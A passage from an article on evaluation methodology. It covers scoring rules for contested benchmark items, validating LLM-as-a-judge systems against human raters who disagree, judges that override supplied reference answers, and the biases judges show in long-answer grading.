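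With 400 questions in the same proportions, A would be 2 to 11 points ahead under the two-of-five rule, and B would be 3 to 12 points ahead under the majority rule. Both results would then be significant, in opposite directions. Collecting more data can't settle which rule to use, so the team should choose one before it sees the scores.

### Reporting checklist

The right-hand column shows what a report on A and B might contain if the benchmark were for a search tool.

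| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use and scoring rule, with the date of the choice | Search tool; an answer is required if two of five raters find one; chosen before testing |
| Number of questions, raters and votes per question | 100 questions, 500 raters, five votes per question |
| Who judged which system | The same raters judged both systems' replies to a question |
| Definition of a contested question | At least 30% of raters on each side in a larger follow-up vote |
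| Results on clear questions | 72 of 80 right for both systems |
| Results on contested questions | 20 questions, 40% of votes for "answerable"; A answered all 20, B abstained on all 20 |
| Difference under the chosen rule, with its interval | A ahead by 6.5 points (2 behind to 15 ahead) |
| Difference under at least one other rule | B ahead by 7.3 points under a majority rule (1 behind to 16 ahead) |
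| What the interval allows for | New questions and new raters |
| Score of a simple forecast, if the benchmark uses soft labels | Brier score of a system that always predicts 50% |
| Questions removed, with reasons | None |
| Data released | Every vote, with an anonymous number for each rater |

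## Testing an automated judge against people who disagree

A judge model can grade thousands of long answers overnight, but teams need to check its grades. Most long answers have no answer key, so teams collect human labels for a sample and count how often the judge's labels match. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026) warns against skipping this step. A team that skips it can still estimate how much its scores vary from sample to sample, but that margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that the judge grades poorly.

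Testing an automated judge against human labels works well when careful raters agree, but the results are hard to interpret when they don't. Suppose ten raters split six to four on whether an answer is acceptable. The usual method keeps the majority label, so a judge that sides with the four loses a point, just as it would for accepting an answer that all ten rejected. The lost point doesn't show whether the judge misread the answer or took the same reasonable view as four of the raters.

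### One forced label or every defensible one

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) say an item has "rating indeterminacy" when a rater could reasonably give it more than one label. They compare forced choice, where a rater picks one label, with response sets, where a rater ticks every label that seems reasonable. With a response set, a rater who thinks the stored answer to the "call of duty zombie" question is acceptable as a rough description but not as a story can tick both "acceptable" and "not acceptable".

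Their model gives three reasons why forced votes differ. Raters interpret an item differently, they make slips, and those who find several labels reasonable still have to pick one. For each item,

forced votes = F × E × θ

Here θ is the share of raters who would hold each response set after careful reading. E gives the probability that a slip turns one set into another, and F gives the probability that a rater with a particular set picks each label. A forced-choice study records only the vote shares on the left-hand side. With two labels there are three possible sets (either label alone, or both), so the two vote shares can't determine the shares of all three.

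An 80–20 vote for "acceptable" could mean that 80% of raters think only that label is reasonable and 20% think only the other one is. It could also mean that every rater finds both labels reasonable, and 80% give the answer the benefit of the doubt. In the second case every rater sees grounds for rejecting the answer, compared with one in five in the first.

This can change which judge looks best. Suppose a team has 100 answers and wants to flag every one that at least half of careful raters would consider reasonable to reject. Raters find 60 clearly acceptable and 20 clearly unacceptable. On the other 20, every rater considers both labels reasonable, but most pick "acceptable" when they must choose one. Judge P also ticks both labels on those 20, but picks "not acceptable" when it must choose one. Judge Q ticks only "acceptable" on those 20, and also accepts five of the clearly unacceptable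 answers.

| Measure | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority of forced votes | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Ticks the same labels as the raters | 100 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Average squared distance from the raters' ticks | 0 | 0.30 |
| Answers flagged, out of the 40 it should flag | 40 | 15 |

For each label, the squared distance compares the share of raters who ticked it with the judge's ticks. A team with only the forced votes would choose Q, which misses 25 of the 40 answers.

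To see whether such reversals happen with real models, Guerdan and colleagues built 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, on properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, and ran nine commercial models as judges. For each common agreement measure, they picked the judge that scored best, then checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated what share of outputs has some property. Judges picked with forced-choice ratings did up to 31% worse than judges picked with response sets. An earlier draft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), reported a 34% loss for five models that rated toxic comments.

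When judges chose the negative label for a summary's fluency, the chance that they also rated the positive label reasonable varied widely between models, from about 0.1 to 0.53. On this task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On a task from SNLI, one judge came first by both standards, so forced-choice measures don't always lead to the wrong choice of judge.

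The main weakness of the study is that nobody collected response sets from people. The datasets contained only forced votes, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the rest. They varied the chance that a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in the models. The experiments therefore show what happens if people are as undecided as the models, not whether they are. When that chance was below roughly 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets. That measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human vote shares *h* to the judge's shares *j*:

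Σ *h* log(*h* / *j*)

This formula heavily penalises a judge that gives little weight to a label many people chose. It did worse with *h* and *j* swapped.

They first recommend telling raters what to do when torn, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, they recommend response sets, which take raters more effort. A team that already has forced votes can collect both forced votes and response sets for a small subset of items and use them to estimate F. With 100 paired ratings, this worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

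### References that contradict what the judge has learned

Many automated judges receive a reference answer and instructions to grade against it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. Each question had an original reference, a swapped one, and a sentence-length answer matching each. Pairing each answer with each reference gives four verdicts per question, and the judge should accept an answer only when it matches the reference supplied.

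The questions came from four short-answer datasets, and the thirteen judges were GPT models from OpenAI, Llama models from Meta and Qwen models from Alibaba. A random swap replaced the reference answer with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, while a plausible swap replaced it with a believable wrong answer. When the reference was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the random swap was someone who isn't a footballer, and the plausible swap was another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann.

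The drops were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Original reference | Random swap | Drop with a plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 13.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 22.0 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 19.1 points |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.3 points |

Half of the correct verdicts are rejections, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. A judge that graded against the true answers instead of the reference would score zero. The judges' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the swapped reference.

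Lee and colleagues have good evidence that a judge's knowledge from training causes the drop. The drop nearly disappeared when they used the judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference. It was larger when the swapped answer was a famous person and when the question was about a fact that never changes. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points for random swaps but reduced it for plausible ones.

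They call this a fundamental limitation of judge models, which seems too strong given their own results. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 did far better than the ordinary one. The problem may mostly affect older judges, though a team can easily check for it by swapping some references.

Whether ignoring the reference is a fault depends on the judge's job. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge told to apply a reference should do so, even if the reference looks odd. The reference may be newer than the model's training data, or a benchmark may use false premises deliberately. A judge that overrides references on some topics but not others also grades by an unwritten standard.

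But the random and plausible swaps were all false, so a judge that rejected an answer matching one was factually correct. Real references are sometimes wrong too, and a judge that follows them then penalises systems that answer correctly. A capable judge may notice such errors, as Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have done with the medical answer keys. A team can have the judge follow the reference and still catch its errors by asking separately whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference looks wrong. The team then scores systems on the first reply and sends the second to a person.

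A reference can also be right for one reading of the question and useless for another. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade answers to AmbigQA's questions, and a check of 30 verdicts by hand found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference was for the reading that asks who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The system wrote about the two characters and made that clear, but the judge ignored the reference and accepted the answer.

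The judge was wrong under its instructions, but Baan and colleagues consider the system's reading much more obvious than the stored one and find the answer hard to fault. They describe the two characters as unnamed, although Dr. Seuss's book names the girl Sally, so a stricter checker might recheck the answer. The judge was therefore right in 29 of 30 cases, or in all 30 if the test allows other readings. One error in 30 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 17%.

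The same decision affects the systems' scores much more. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions directly, the judge marked 59.1% of its answers correct against one randomly chosen reading, and 75.6% when any of the listed readings counted. A team has to decide which readings to accept before it can attribute that 16.5-point gap to errors by the system or the judge.

### What judges reward in long answers

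How closely an automated judge matches people depends partly on the kind of question. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected human ratings of correctness and informativeness for 2,079 answers by seven language models. They compared these ratings with scores from GPT-4, which was given detailed criteria, and with word-overlap scores. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the human ratings, averaged over the seven models.

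| Questions | GPT-4 as judge | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA, ambiguous factual questions | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| ANTIQUE, open questions from Yahoo! Answers | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| WikiEval, factual questions from Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The judge did much better than word overlap on open questions, where good answers share few words, but worse on WikiEval. For ANTIQUE, the paper's own overall figure is 0.85, higher than for any of the seven models alone. It probably pools all the models' answers, in which case it also reflects how well the judge distinguishes strong models from weak ones.

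An automated judge's scores can correlate well with people's even when the judge applies a different standard. On ASQA, most human scores were close to 5, while GPT-4o's clustered around 3. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 each gave their own answers higher scores than the other two judges did, though this didn't change the ranking. The judges seldom gave a long answer a low score, and on ANTIQUE their scores rose with length more than people's did. When models were close, minor judge settings could affect their ranking. On WikiEval, changing how much randomness GPT-4o used as a judge moved its own answers from fourth place to sixth or to second.

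The study has 4,158 human ratings of 2,079 answers on two qualities, or one rating per quality for each answer. So it can't show how much two raters would have differed, or whether the judge's errors were on answers that people disagree about.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, studied which qualities people prefer in long answers. They gathered 1.3 million comparisons between pairs of answers from chatbot users, an earlier expert study, and votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. For a balanced sample of about 5,000 of these, they used software and language models to score each answer on nine features. They then used a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to predict the preferred answer from the differences in scores.

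Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). Conciseness had a weight of 0.17, the use of examples 0.12 and factuality only 0.05, while relevance had a negative weight of −0.31. People may still care about truth despite factuality's low weight, because the automated score may measure factuality poorly. About 70% of the sample also came from forum votes, and the voters may not have checked anything. But training a judge to match such votes does little to make it check facts.

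The simple model correctly predicted people's choices 68.3% of the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout did so 68% to 69% of the time, and giving GPT-4o definitions of the nine features raised its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The limit for such noisy votes may be close to 70%, but checking this would require repeated votes on the same pairs.

Jahan and colleagues also ran checks that need no human labels:

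- **Consistency:** a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. GPT-4o violated this rule in 4.7% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%.
- **Order:** swapping the two answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by about two points. This understates the problem, because verdicts that flip from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out.
- **Spelling:** small changes to the letters in important words cut GPT-4o's accuracy by about 11% in relative terms, though a person could still read the text.

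GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with people. This suggests a bias toward longer answers, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing how often people chose the shorter answer overall.

Splitting an answer into claims is a common way to make a judge more careful. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested judges that compared an answer with a reference and labelled it supported, partly supported or unsupported. "Atomic" judges listed separate claims from the answer, the reference or both, and checked each one, while "holistic" judges considered the whole answer against a list of criteria. On ASQA, 200 of the 400 answers were copies of the reference. The other 200 contained only half of the short answers needed, so the right label was "partly supported".

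| Judge | Lists claims in the answer | Holistic | Lists claims in the reference | Lists both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

A judge that checks only what an answer contains can easily overlook what it omits. When GPT-4.1 listed the answer's claims, it recognised 16% of the incomplete answers. When it listed the reference's claims instead, it recognised 87% and processed about 28% more text than with the holistic method. On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers are popular misconceptions, listing the answer's claims worked at least as well as the holistic method for every judge.

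Listing the reference's claims is almost the same procedure that defined the ASQA labels, so its success on them was expected. Zhang also labelled 60 items by hand and was more forgiving about omissions. On those labels, judges that listed the answer's claims did better than holistic judges, the reverse of the order in the table. Sixty items labelled by one person are weak evidence about which method is better, but the reversal does show that a team has to decide how much omissions matter before it can choose a judge.

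None of these studies of long answers includes the strongest models of late 2026, so their accuracy figures may be a poor guide to current judges. Their finding that the winner changes with the label standard is less likely to become outdated, because it depends on what people asked the judges to do.

### Why matching the human rate is not enough

An automated judge is not necessarily as good as a person just because it agrees with a rater as often as two raters agree with each other, say 79% of the time. Teams often use this comparison to defend a judge.

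If all raters agree on half of the items and split 70–30 on the other half, two random raters will agree on every item in the first half and on 58% in the second (0.7² + 0.3²), or 79% overall. A judge that always gives the more popular label on the contested items will match a random rater on 70% of them. It can therefore mislabel 12% of the items that all raters agree on and still match a random rater on 79% of items overall.

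The people may also share a mistake with the judge. If a judge had agreed with the first raters that the woman wearing headphones was listening to music, its error would have been scored as correct. Shared tastes also raise agreement. A judge that always picked the longer answer would have matched Xu and colleagues' experts about as often as Jahan and colleagues' judges matched people, though on different data. We therefore can't tell from a high agreement rate whether a judge understands the answers or has picked up such a shortcut.

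The human agreement rate also depends on who the raters are. Hwang and colleagues' automated scores matched near experts more often than deep experts, though the samples were small. If raters are so confused or careless that they agree little more than chance would predict, almost any automated judge will agree with them as often as they agree with each other.

### A test with two results

The following procedure combines the safeguards from these studies. It gives one result for clear items and another for contested ones.

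1. Write down the judge's job. State whether it must follow the reference, how much omissions count, and whether other readings of the question are acceptable.
2. Draw items from the answers that the judge will actually grade. Add some that are likely to get the rarer label.
3. Ask ten people to choose one label for each item, and then to tick every label they consider reasonable. Call an item clear if at least nine chose the same label, and contested otherwise.
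4. Have new people label the same items. Agreement within the first group will be high on the clear items simply because it was used to select them, so only the new labels give a fair human rate.
5. Give the judge both forms, several times each. If it compares two answers, show them in both orders. Count the verdicts that change.
6. Have a person examine every mismatch on the clear items, without knowing which verdict came from the judge, and record whether the judge, the first group or the reference was wrong.
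7. On the contested items, compare the judge's ticks with people's, and report which way it leans when forced to choose. Don't report accuracy against the majority.
8. Swap the references on some of the clear items, and add padding to the worse answer in some pairs.

With 200 items, of which 140 are clear, the results might look like this:

| Result | New raters | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear items: matches the first group's label | 97% | 95% (133 of 140; interval 90% to 98%) |
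| Clear items: cause of the judge's 7 mismatches | | Judge wrong in 4, reference wrong in 2, another valid reading in 1 |
| Contested items: chooses "acceptable" when forced | 55% | 80% |
| Contested items: ticks both labels | 45% | 10% |
| Verdicts that change on repetition | | 3% |
| Swapped references: follows the one supplied | | 46 of 50 |

This judge does nearly as well as a new rater on the clear items. On the contested ones it is much more lenient than people, so a system that writes many borderline answers would get a better score from the judge than from people. The judge also seldom ticks both labels on contested items, so the team couldn't use its ticks to find those answers. The team would have to keep paying people to label a random sample of new answers from each system.
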